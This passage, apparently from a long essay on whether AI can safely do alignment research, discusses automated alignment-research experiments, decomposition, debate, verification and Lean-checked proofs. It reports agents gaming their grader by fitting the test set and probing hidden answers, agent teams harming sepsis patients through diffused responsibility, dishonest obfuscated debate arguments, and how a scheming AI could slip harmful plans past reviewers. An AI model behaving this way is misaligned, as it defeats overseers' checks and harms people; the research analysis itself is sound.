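A reader of the 2021 dialogue argued that an AI might be better than people at alignment research and still be unable to carry out a pivotal act. Human researchers can't carry one out either, yet both Yudkowsky and the reader thought it worthwhile for them to work on alignment. The reader admitted that this range of capability might be so narrow that AI would cross it very quickly.

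The argument makes it plausible that such a range exists, but not that an AI within it is safe. The reader also pointed out that safety measures often reduce capability, for instance by letting an AI act only when it is very confident. An AI without those restraints might become able to cause a catastrophe before a restrained one became able to prevent it.

Carlsmith claimed that an AI able to take control could probably also do expert alignment research. One of his readers doubted this, suggesting that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would be more likely to seize power than to solve alignment. Carlsmith accepted that AI might pass through such a stage, but said it wasn't the case he was mainly concerned with. In *The Problem*, which sets out its case, MIRI expects weak AIs to have a strange mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills. If so, whether AIs become skilled at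 research or politics first will depend partly on what developers train them to do.

### How fast AI crosses the range

How much alignment research people and AIs can do before AI becomes dangerous matters more than how many months they have to do it. Suppose that, without AI's help, developers would take four years to get from an AI that is useful for alignment research to one that is dangerous. If AI made all research four times faster, they would take one year, but alignment researchers would still do four years' work in that time. If AI made alignment research only twice as fast while other research still went four times faster, alignment researchers would do two years' work, half of what they would have done without AI.

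Christiano says that AI speeds up both alignment research and research on making AI more capable, so self-improvement needn't lead straight to disaster. But it may not speed them up equally. A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that research on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate, because companies can ultimately measure their progress by revenue, while people have to judge alignment for themselves. Companies can also recover from a failed attempt to make an AI more capable, but may not survive a failed attempt to align one. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible and said it made laws and norms to slow AI down more important.

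Developers would also have to halt the AI's progress at the right point. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* predicts that AI will improve gradually until it can do research autonomously, then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. On this view, developers would get a useful AI before superintelligence, but would struggle to keep it at that level long enough to use it.

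### AI agents that did alignment research

In 2026, AI agents did some alignment research better than people had. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had them work on how a weak supervisor can train a stronger student, a problem people will face when they supervise AIs smarter than themselves. In the experiment, a small language model took the place of the people. It labelled training examples, often wrongly, and a model about eight times its size learned from the labels. In the main test, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

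The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered. A score of 0 meant that the student did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best scored 0.23. Then nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, those scores would put the student's accuracy at 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

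The comparison somewhat favours the agents. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents worked for five days after people had spent seven days on the problem, and Wen and colleagues gave the agents the people's code to build on. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set part of the search, so some of the improvement may come from fitting it.

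Most of the agents' ideas were easy to understand. One method estimated when the teacher was likely to be wrong, combined each of the teacher's labels with the stronger model's own prediction, and trained the student on the corrected labels. It then repeated the process using what the student had learned, and scored 0.78. The researchers spent far less time checking such ideas than they would have spent inventing them, which supports Leike's view that judging is easier, at least when experiments can help.

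The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On a set of mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they didn't need the teacher. On a set of programming problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also worked out the hidden answers to the five examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers tried to block these methods, but the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours.

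The results carried over unevenly to new tasks and a larger model. The researchers tried two of the agents' ideas from the chat test on mathematics and programming, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the stronger model's own guesses were worse. They also tried the unreliable-witness method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by half a point, no more than chance variation. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's opinions well enough, but they also observe that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

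In a second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents invent training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure that developers already measure, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The agents had to improve scores on several safety tests at once without making the model much less capable. Their best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the improvement carried over to a test they hadn't trained against. This is closer to the work developers need, although a model can do well on tests of deception and still behave badly in untested situations.

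At the price Wen and colleagues paid, $100 million would buy about 4.4 million hours of agents' work, equal to more than 2,000 years of full-time work by one person. Even a short period when AI is capable enough to help and still safe could therefore produce a lot of research on problems where a computer can score the results. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments on large models, and many alignment problems can't be scored this way.

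### How much autonomy the work needed

Some of the agents' work needed very little autonomy. A person could have chosen each experiment and had a language model write the code, run the training and compare the results. A system that did only this would save a lot of labour without planning anything beyond the next program.

The agents did better with more freedom, however. In early trials, Wen and colleagues made them propose an idea, plan it, write the code, test it and run it in full, in that order. This worked worse than setting no order. When free to choose, the agents ran a quick, small experiment to check an idea's main assumption, and trained a model in full only if the assumption held. Having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance also worked badly, because many sensible-sounding ideas failed in practice and the agents needed to change course.

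The researchers also argue that an agent has an advantage over a program that keeps the highest-scoring ideas and varies them at random. If a bad setting makes training fail, such a program may abandon a good idea, while an agent can read the records, find the fault and try again. The trials support Gillen's claim that this ability helps with research.

But the agents used that ability on a narrow problem: working in separate sandboxes for a few days, they searched over training methods for two small models. The work didn't require lasting goals or an understanding of the people overseeing them. The cheating shows that their search could extend to the system that graded them. That did little harm when the grader was a program scoring chatbot preferences, but would be much more worrying if the graders were people deciding whether to release a powerful AI.

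The researchers also made several of the most important decisions themselves. They chose the problem, the data and the score, and decided which results to believe. They also gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few familiar approaches, and their scores rose more slowly and ended lower. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to become designing tests that agents can work on without exploiting the tests' flaws.

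For work like this, AI reached the usefulness threshold before the danger threshold, since the agents ran on a model that Anthropic had already released to the public. The same isn't yet true of everything Carlsmith's AI researcher would do. Deciding which problems matter and whether the evidence makes a sound safety case takes a much broader understanding of AI and its users, and Bowkis and colleagues fear that errors in these decisions would go unnoticed. People could make the decisions themselves while agents did the experiments, but they would need enough time to do so at human speed.

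## Dividing hard problems into safe subtasks

Anthropic's research agents each had a few days, a sandbox and a narrow problem. Some researchers hope to narrow the work much further through *decomposition*, which means splitting a problem into subtasks, each small enough for a limited worker to solve or check. A worker might see one small question, answer it within a day and then stop. It would have no time to carry out a long plan and wouldn't see the whole problem. Many such workers might together solve a problem that people can't, without any single system needing to do dangerous thinking.

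### People who consult copies of themselves

Christiano described an idealised version in 2016, in which a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. When someone asks him a hard question, Hugh splits it into easier ones and puts those to the machine. In effect he is asking copies of himself, who can split their questions and ask further copies. A copy with a simple enough question answers it directly, and the answers travel back up until the first Hugh can combine them. If every copy asks ten questions, the sixth layer down contains a million copies. Christiano called this tree HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

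Nobody can hire a million copies of Hugh, so Christiano proposed *amplification*, which trains a model to imitate the tree a layer at a time:

1. A person answers questions with help from several copies of a weak model.
2. Developers train a new model to give the answers that the person and the copies reached together.
3. The person works with several copies of the new model on harder questions, and developers train the next model on those answers.

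In each round, the person and the assistants should together be more capable than the model they are training, so they can supervise it.

Training undoes part of the division, though. Each worker in the tree is limited, but training combines the thinking of many workers into one network, which after enough rounds would be powerful in its own right. That network wouldn't be passively safe, so people would have to trust that training had preserved the good intentions of the person it started from.

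### Separate services

Drexler, whose molecular factories Yudkowsky uses as his example, proposed a looser division in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to grow as a collection of services, each doing a bounded job. To design a bridge, people might use one service to propose designs, another to look for weaknesses and another to estimate costs, and then choose a design themselves. Many services could also share the work of developing new AI, so progress could speed up without any one agent improving itself.

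Drexler's services could far outperform people at their assigned jobs. For safety, he relied on limits to each job's scope, time and resources, whereas Christiano relied on imitating a person. Today's protein-design programs fit Drexler's picture well. BindCraft, for example, designs a protein and stops. Language models fit it less well because the same model can write code, plan experiments and discuss politics. Giving it a small job limits what it does but not the knowledge it contains.

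### People who each saw one piece

Ought, a nonprofit that worked on decomposition, tested the idea on people before language models were good enough to use. In its 2018 relay experiments, programmers took turns on mathematical programming puzzles. Each worked for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next person.

In a later experiment that Ought reported in 2020, participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each person saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. The groups caught some bad arguments, because a false claim often needed an implausible step. But participants disagreed so much about which steps were valid that Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments of only a few steps.

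Longer chains make the problem much worse. At 99% reliability per step, a worker has about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake.

Now suppose that three workers attempt each step independently and the majority answer wins. The vote comes out right if all three workers are right or exactly two are:

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.999702

Tripling the work therefore raises the chance of getting through all 1,000 steps from nearly zero to 0.999702¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.74.

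### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger form of voting to complete a much longer task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading language models that tried to write out all the moves themselves did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

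The researchers used a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each prompt contained the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The program kept querying new copies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded replies that were very long or in the wrong format, because a rambling reply usually meant the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

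If a copy is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong answer it might give, the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

*p*ᵏ ÷ (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

With a lead of three votes, workers that are right 99% of the time would have about a 34% chance of finishing all the moves. At 99.9%, roughly the small model's reliability, their chance of finishing is also about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

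The puzzle is unusually easy to split. The researchers put a known, working method in the prompt. The next worker needs only a few lines of information, since it doesn't matter how the disks reached their positions. Each step also has one correct answer, so a program can count votes by looking for exact matches. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *insight*, finding a plan, from *execution*, carrying it out, and they tested only execution. They acknowledge that a short computer program could also have solved the puzzle.

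They argue that the approach could make AI safer because developers can tightly restrict what each worker sees and does, and because workers on separate steps would find it hard to collude. That seems right for work of this kind. But it isn't a counterexample to premise 3, because the workers didn't need to search for a plan.

### Mistakes that workers share

Voting works only if the workers make different mistakes. If three workers always fail on the same steps, the chance of completing the 1,000-step task goes back to 0.00004. Even if only one error in ten is shared, so that each step has a 0.1% chance of every worker going wrong together, the chance of success with three workers falls from 0.74 to about 0.29. A hundred workers couldn't raise it above 0.37, because the chance of getting through all 1,000 steps without a shared error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

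In a trial, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps of the Hanoi puzzle, and it never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If most copies had chosen the same wrong move at that step, more votes would only have made that move more likely to win.

Research problems are likely to be worse in this respect. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research agents to make more correlated mistakes than human researchers do, because the agents share weights, data and training methods. If a thousand copies learned the same mistaken idea about alignment, a majority vote among them would favor the wrong answer.

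### Insight that may not split

Yudkowsky doubted that decomposition could produce insight at all. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (MIRI, 2018), he imagines workers who each live for one day, starting out with arithmetic and bright enough to learn algebra by evening. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses calculus to account for how the loss surface curves. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the method in a design.

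The workers could still produce the invention by following instructions they didn't understand. Yudkowsky compares them to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who speaks only English but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The man can't use the system to order the food he likes. Similarly, good people who operate a machine they don't understand can't make it good, because they can't tell what it is doing.

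Christiano replied that the difficulties Yudkowsky described were real, but he didn't see why overcoming them should be as hard as solving alignment from scratch. He thought they disagreed about how far mental work can be divided, and he wanted to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiments.

Language models have weakened Yudkowsky's example. A copy of a current model that runs for only a day already knows calculus, so it doesn't need to spend that day learning algebra. But the difficulty returns for any idea that takes more than a day's thought beyond what the model learned in training. Developers could use models that know more or run longer, but each such change makes it less obvious that the models are harmless.

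Yudkowsky also argued that the imitator would be dangerous. Imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them, just as building a Go program that plays indistinguishably from an old master is harder than building one that beats him. So he expected that an AI would already be very powerful if it could faithfully imitate even fairly dull people, including when thousands of them work together in a strange bureaucracy. Developers would need to align it before they could use it to solve alignment.

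Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic. He hoped to use imitations that make plenty of mistakes but don't search for anything harmful, and to add separate methods for inspecting how they think. Developers have since released language models that imitate people's writing fairly well, and none has caused a catastrophe. This supports Christiano's view that rough imitation is possible below the danger threshold, but it is weaker evidence about whether rough imitations would stay well-intentioned if developers combined millions of them.

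Both men also worried that dividing up the work would make AI too slow. Yudkowsky could accept a method that made AI about 20 times slower, but not a million times slower. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the plan fail, because less careful developers would get ahead. The Hanoi system needed at least three calls to the model for every move, and a problem that required long discussion between workers would need far more.

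### Who chooses the pieces

Meyerson and colleagues assumed that somebody had already divided the task into steps. They call it a central open question whether some important problems are impossible to divide or take too much computation to divide. In a preliminary experiment, they had some agents propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals. The results were promising for multiplying large numbers, but schools already teach a good way to split multiplication into steps.

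Some tasks that might help end the acute risk period divide naturally into pieces. To enforce an international halt, one worker could examine a single data centre's electricity records without knowing anything about other data centres. Securing the world's software involves checking many separate programs. Designing a molecular factory is harder to divide, because someone has to understand the whole machine well enough to decide what each part must do.

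Some alignment research can be divided among agents, such as testing different training methods, but judging the results as a whole requires an overview. If one AI has that overview and chooses subtasks by predicting what they will achieve, it is doing the outcome-directed search that decomposition was supposed to avoid. In Christiano's tree, each person splits only their own question, so no one plans the whole, but then nobody may be able to tell whether the parts together solve the original problem.

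### Debate

A tree with a million answers is also far too large for anyone to read. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AIs argue over an answer in short statements while a person judges which of them has given the most true and useful information. In the recursive version, one debater breaks its answer into subclaims, the other picks one to challenge, and the first breaks that one down in turn. If each claim is split into ten, six levels deep, the judge has to settle only one of the million claims at the bottom.

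Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single call to a software library, and then to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

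In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described debates in which people played the debaters and the judge, often on physics questions. The researchers found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, when debaters used ambiguous words and later changed their meaning, the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater who had made the statement. But they found no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, in which both sides can know that an argument contains a mistake but neither can find it.

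Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is a 617-digit number that a fast test shows is not prime, though nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some chosen value and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an honest opponent who could always tell which one was false could factor the number. They didn't expect this trick to fool a judge, but in the physics debates they could build dishonest arguments that they couldn't tell from honest ones. They kept adding plausible subclaims, each with about an even chance of being false if the main answer was wrong, until they had assumed enough falsehoods to prove that answer.

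They thought this could seriously limit amplification too. A person who combines answers from many assistants can trust the result only if the argument is small enough for someone to find a single mistake, or if it still holds despite a few mistakes.

### Betting on where the mistake is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to overcome this by giving the debaters different jobs. One debater, the *prover*, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only gives each subclaim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a claim a person can judge. The prover earns points by correctly predicting the estimator's errors.

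Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and doesn't know which one. The estimator can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. That probability is nearly right for whichever subclaim the prover picks, so the prover gains very little, and not knowing where the mistake is no longer protects it.

But an honest prover must avoid arguments that small errors could overturn. If 66 of 99 studies support a drug, the majority stands even if 16 of them turn out to be wrong. If only 50 support it, a single bad study reverses the conclusion. The method is meant to reject fragile arguments like this, even true ones, because it can't distinguish them from fragile false ones. The original proof used an incorrect definition of this requirement, which a version from July 2026 corrects.

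*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method for the same kind of problem. The second debater wins at once by showing that the argument is too fragile, and otherwise picks a subclaim at random, with carefully chosen odds. If the first debater claims that 66 of 99 studies support a conclusion when fewer than half do, at least 17 of those claims are false, so each random check has about a one-in-four chance of picking a false one. In a debate five levels deep, one run has at least a 1-in-1,024 chance of finding a false claim at the bottom. Several thousand runs would very likely find one, whereas the full tree, with 99 subclaims at every level, has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

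In the earlier method, the honest estimator's strategy could depend on what the prover did, and the guarantee held only on average across many questions. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best policy on every question, whatever the other does. They also prove that no method can do substantially better on these problems if it can use human judgement only by querying it.

That result does not cover a lot of useful reasoning. When a conclusion needs all 99 subclaims to be true, one false subclaim overturns it, and the new method saves no work over checking the whole tree. Long proofs often have this form, and so do designs in which every part has to work. Arguments that draw on many sources of evidence are less fragile, but they bring back the problem of shared errors. Bowkis and colleagues note that debate still lacks a good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend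 on one another. If 40 of the studies used the same faulty measurements, counting them as 40 independent pieces of evidence would be misleading even if both debaters described every study honestly.

The theory also assumes that a person judges the final claims correctly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary debates about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. Human judges chose correctly 41% of the time before reading a debate and 58% afterwards. People who heard from a single AI adviser didn't improve.

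About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic, so debate did help people correct their mistakes. But with only two possible answers, 58% is not much better than guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance. A tree of workers would need far more reliable judgements than these.

### Safe parts, unsafe teams

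Even if every worker answers correctly, the whole system may be dangerous. Soares's remark about a loop of AI and people also applies to a tree of workers. If the workers together keep noticing obstacles and finding ways around them, the tree steers events, however little each worker contributes. Christiano accepts that well-meaning workers can carry out a harmful search without realising it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a system that generates text and keeps whatever its workers approve of most strongly, which he expects would end up manipulating them.

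Christiano answers that harmful search has specific causes, so people should combine workers only in ways that avoid those causes. A tree of workers also has an advantage over a single network, because the workers communicate in words that people can read. This advantage is much smaller with a million messages than with a hundred.

A team of current AI agents can behave worse than its members would alone. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine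 copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder.

The teams' programs missed more sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did. The gap in the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and five points or less with two less capable models. But greater capability didn't always widen the gap. When agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

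None of the agents had a harmful goal. They kept to their own parts of the program, and the teams were less likely to run the whole program on real patient data, notice that it would harm people, or try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but explained the gap less well for the news recommender.

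Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down what safety required of the whole system and for one coder to be responsible for meeting those requirements, with permission to change anyone's work.

This remedy weakens the case for getting safety from decomposition, because the safety lead needs to understand the whole system and have authority over all of it. The work was divided so that no worker would need either. Giving one worker both is harmless in a small hospital program. But in a project to stop every dangerous AI developer, an AI serving as safety lead would have to understand the people involved and how the plan would affect them, which would bring it much closer to being dangerously agentic. A person could take the role instead, but only if the project were simple enough for a person to understand as a whole.

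## Outputs that people can and cannot check

In points 28 to 30 of his 2022 list, Yudkowsky concludes that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before using it. He reasons that people need an AI only for a plan to end the acute risk period that they couldn't find themselves, so the AI must know something they don't, at least that the plan's actions lead to the result they want. People who lack that knowledge can't work out everything else the actions will do. The plan would also take effect in the real world, which nobody fully understands, so inspecting the plan won't tell people whether its consequences will be good.

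He adds that if a human as smart as you wrote a plan to fool you, you couldn't be sure of tracing all its effects. Elsewhere in the list, he imagines showing the design for an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They couldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know.

They could build one and feel the air, though. They would then know that the machine cools a room, even if they never learned how, but not whether it also does something else, such as slowly leak a poisonous gas. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on whether people can rule out harmful side effects, because a catastrophic one could be anywhere in the plan and people might get only one try.

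People can sometimes check a solution that they couldn't have found themselves. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Another of its examples is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. But a site can work well for its users and still have a security hole that lets strangers read their messages.

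### Easier is not the same as easy

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about checking. He writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

Wentworth disagrees. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he looks around his house at his fridge, chair and keyboard. He expects that if he researched any one of them thoroughly, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. He didn't know what to look for when he bought them, so the manufacturers had no reason to do better. He and Christiano had already argued about single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow air out of the room and so draw warm air in from outside. A buyer standing in front of one feels only the cold air.

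Some readers replied that Wentworth was attacking a claim Christiano hadn't made. Christiano had said that checking is easier than producing, not that it is easy. Buying a fridge with hidden faults is still far less work than building one. Wentworth answered that one hard-to-check property is enough for his argument. If people must get that property right to survive an AI and can't check it, they can't safely outsource that AI's alignment.

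This answer is convincing. Christiano's comparison shows that delegating can save a lot of work, but a job can be much easier to check than to do and still be too hard to check reliably.

The two men had also argued about this in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Wentworth objected that developers who select proposals that look good to a reviewer will also select proposals that fool the reviewer. Another commenter imagined 2²⁰⁰ promising-looking proposals, of which only 2¹⁰⁰ would work. Someone who picked one at random would have about one chance in 10³⁰ of getting one that worked, and selecting further for appearance wouldn't improve the odds.

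Christiano pointed out that this kind of counting would also give us reason to distrust human researchers' proposals. Wentworth replied that people have some access to the thinking behind their own proposals and can judge both the thinking and the result. He thought an AI would probably think so differently from us that it could more easily fake a readable line of reasoning than follow one. Christiano is right that counting proves little by itself, because someone trying to solve a problem doesn't pick at random from all the persuasive proposals. But an AI trained only to win reviewers' approval has much less reason to prefer proposals that work.

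Christiano is more hopeful, because a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has found it. It can be extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, for example, but someone who finds one can demonstrate the attack. After looking at entries to a contest for programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, he thought even laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out. People could therefore have AIs search for flaws in other AIs' work, and debate between AIs relies on the same idea. Leike doubted that unaided people would reliably reject bad alignment proposals, but was fairly optimistic about people with this kind of help.

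A search can miss a flaw. One commenter gave the example of AES, a widely used cipher that nobody has proved secure. People trust it because cryptographers spent a long time learning which attacks to look for. The commenter guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning this. Christiano still had no doubt that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one. But the example suggests that checking becomes easy only after researchers have learned how to check, and alignment researchers are still at an early stage of learning this.

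### What a check is worth

Suppose 10% of an AI's plans are harmful, and reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones and approve all the others. Out of 1,000 plans, they approve 900 good ones and 10 harmful ones, so about 1.1% of the approved plans are harmful. That would be a useful filter for many products. But if each harmful plan could cause a global catastrophe, anyone who carried out 100 approved plans would have about a two-in-three chance of carrying out at least one that could.

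Leike noted that rejecting many good plans is acceptable as long as reviewers accept no bad ones, because an AI can always produce more. But strictness helps only if reviewers reject a larger share of the bad plans than of the good ones. If the reviewers in this example also rejected 90% of the good plans, they would approve 90 good plans and 10 harmful ones, so one approved plan in ten would be harmful, the same proportion as with no review.

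The odds are much worse if the AI is trying to get a harmful plan approved. If it can submit 20 harmful plans, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

To have only a 5% chance of missing at least one of 20 harmful plans, reviewers would have to catch about 99.74% of such plans. An AI that had learned what its reviewers overlook might get a harmful plan past them in fewer than 20 attempts.

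What people do after they catch a harmful plan matters as much as how many they catch. If they shut the AI down the first time they catch one, it has only a 10% chance of success, because its first harmful plan must get through. If they mistake the plan for an honest error and ask for another, the AI keeps its remaining attempts. If they also train it on the reviewers' verdicts, it may learn what they miss.

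### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Checking is most reliable in mathematics, though not when people do it unaided. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the definitions and earlier results, so nobody has to understand the proof or trust its author.

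In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said he would be extremely interested in a pivotal act that needed only proofs, even if no one explained them to humans. Such an act would "immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research to pursue", he said, but it wouldn't put humanity "out of the woods", and he didn't know how to build such an AI safely.

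He gave the example of aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He thought a shallow AI that had memorised huge numbers of proof patterns might be able to produce such a proof. But he didn't think solving alignment had much in common with this task.

AI can now write proofs of this difficulty. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains what they proved. The determinant of a square table of numbers is a sum in which some products count as negative, and the permanent is the same sum with every sign positive. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant of an *n* by *n* table grows only as fast as some fixed power of *n*.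 For the permanent, Anthropic's proof shows that it grows at least as fast as

exp(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3)), for some constant *c* > 0

Any fixed power *n*ᵏ equals exp(*k* × log *n*), so the permanent eventually needs more operations than any fixed power of *n*. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), an internal research version of Claude discovered Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's paper also came with a formal version.

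Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found while working with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about a function that determines how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge published no conventional paper, only 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half.

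Other people confirmed the proof within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the four things they checked:

- The statement of the hypothesis was correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiled. Dozens of people ran it and got the same proof file.
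- The code proved the right theorem. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match.
- The proof was valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of those programs took less than 28 minutes. Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run his checks. The result came from separate programs that anyone can run again, so it did not depend on Claude's opinion of its own work.

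The checkers can have bugs too. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year. Some people began to wonder whether an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner hasn't seen an AI try this unless somebody told it to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner built one that is itself formally verified, and it was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

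The 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October are the clearest evidence that people can check an answer they couldn't have found, even without understanding it. When the results came out, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the proofs yet. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called part of its method "some alien craziness". But the proof came with a Lean certificate, so a computer could check it without anyone having to understand it.

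Claude is a general model that writes software and discusses politics as well as proving theorems, so the proofs don't show that anyone has built the shallow, proof-only AI that Yudkowsky described. A proof checker makes it safe to believe Claude's theorem, but it doesn't test what else Claude might do.

### Proving the right statement

Having an AI produce proofs that people can check helps only if some task that would reduce the danger from AI can take the form of a proof. The British funding agency ARIA set up its Safeguarded AI programme to pursue this idea. In the original design, people write a mathematical model of the part of the world that an AI will affect and a specification of what must not happen. The AI then produces a plan or a control system, along with a proof that, if the model is right, the probability of violating the specification stays below an agreed limit. A simple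 program checks the proof. People could use a system like this to balance an electricity grid without understanding the AI or its plan.

They would still have to understand the model and the specification, which is much harder than it sounds. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still had to check that the theorem in Lean was the one they meant. The Riemann hypothesis is short, and mathematicians have studied it for more than 160 years, but even they don't always formalize it the same way. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) mentions that two groups had written different versions, and that its own authors hadn't attempted a formal proof that the two were equivalent.

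Nobody has a comparable definition of "harmless". Wentworth imagines an AI that gives him a proof that a particular fridge is best for him according to his long-term values. He could check every step of the proof and still not know whether its assumptions about his values are right.

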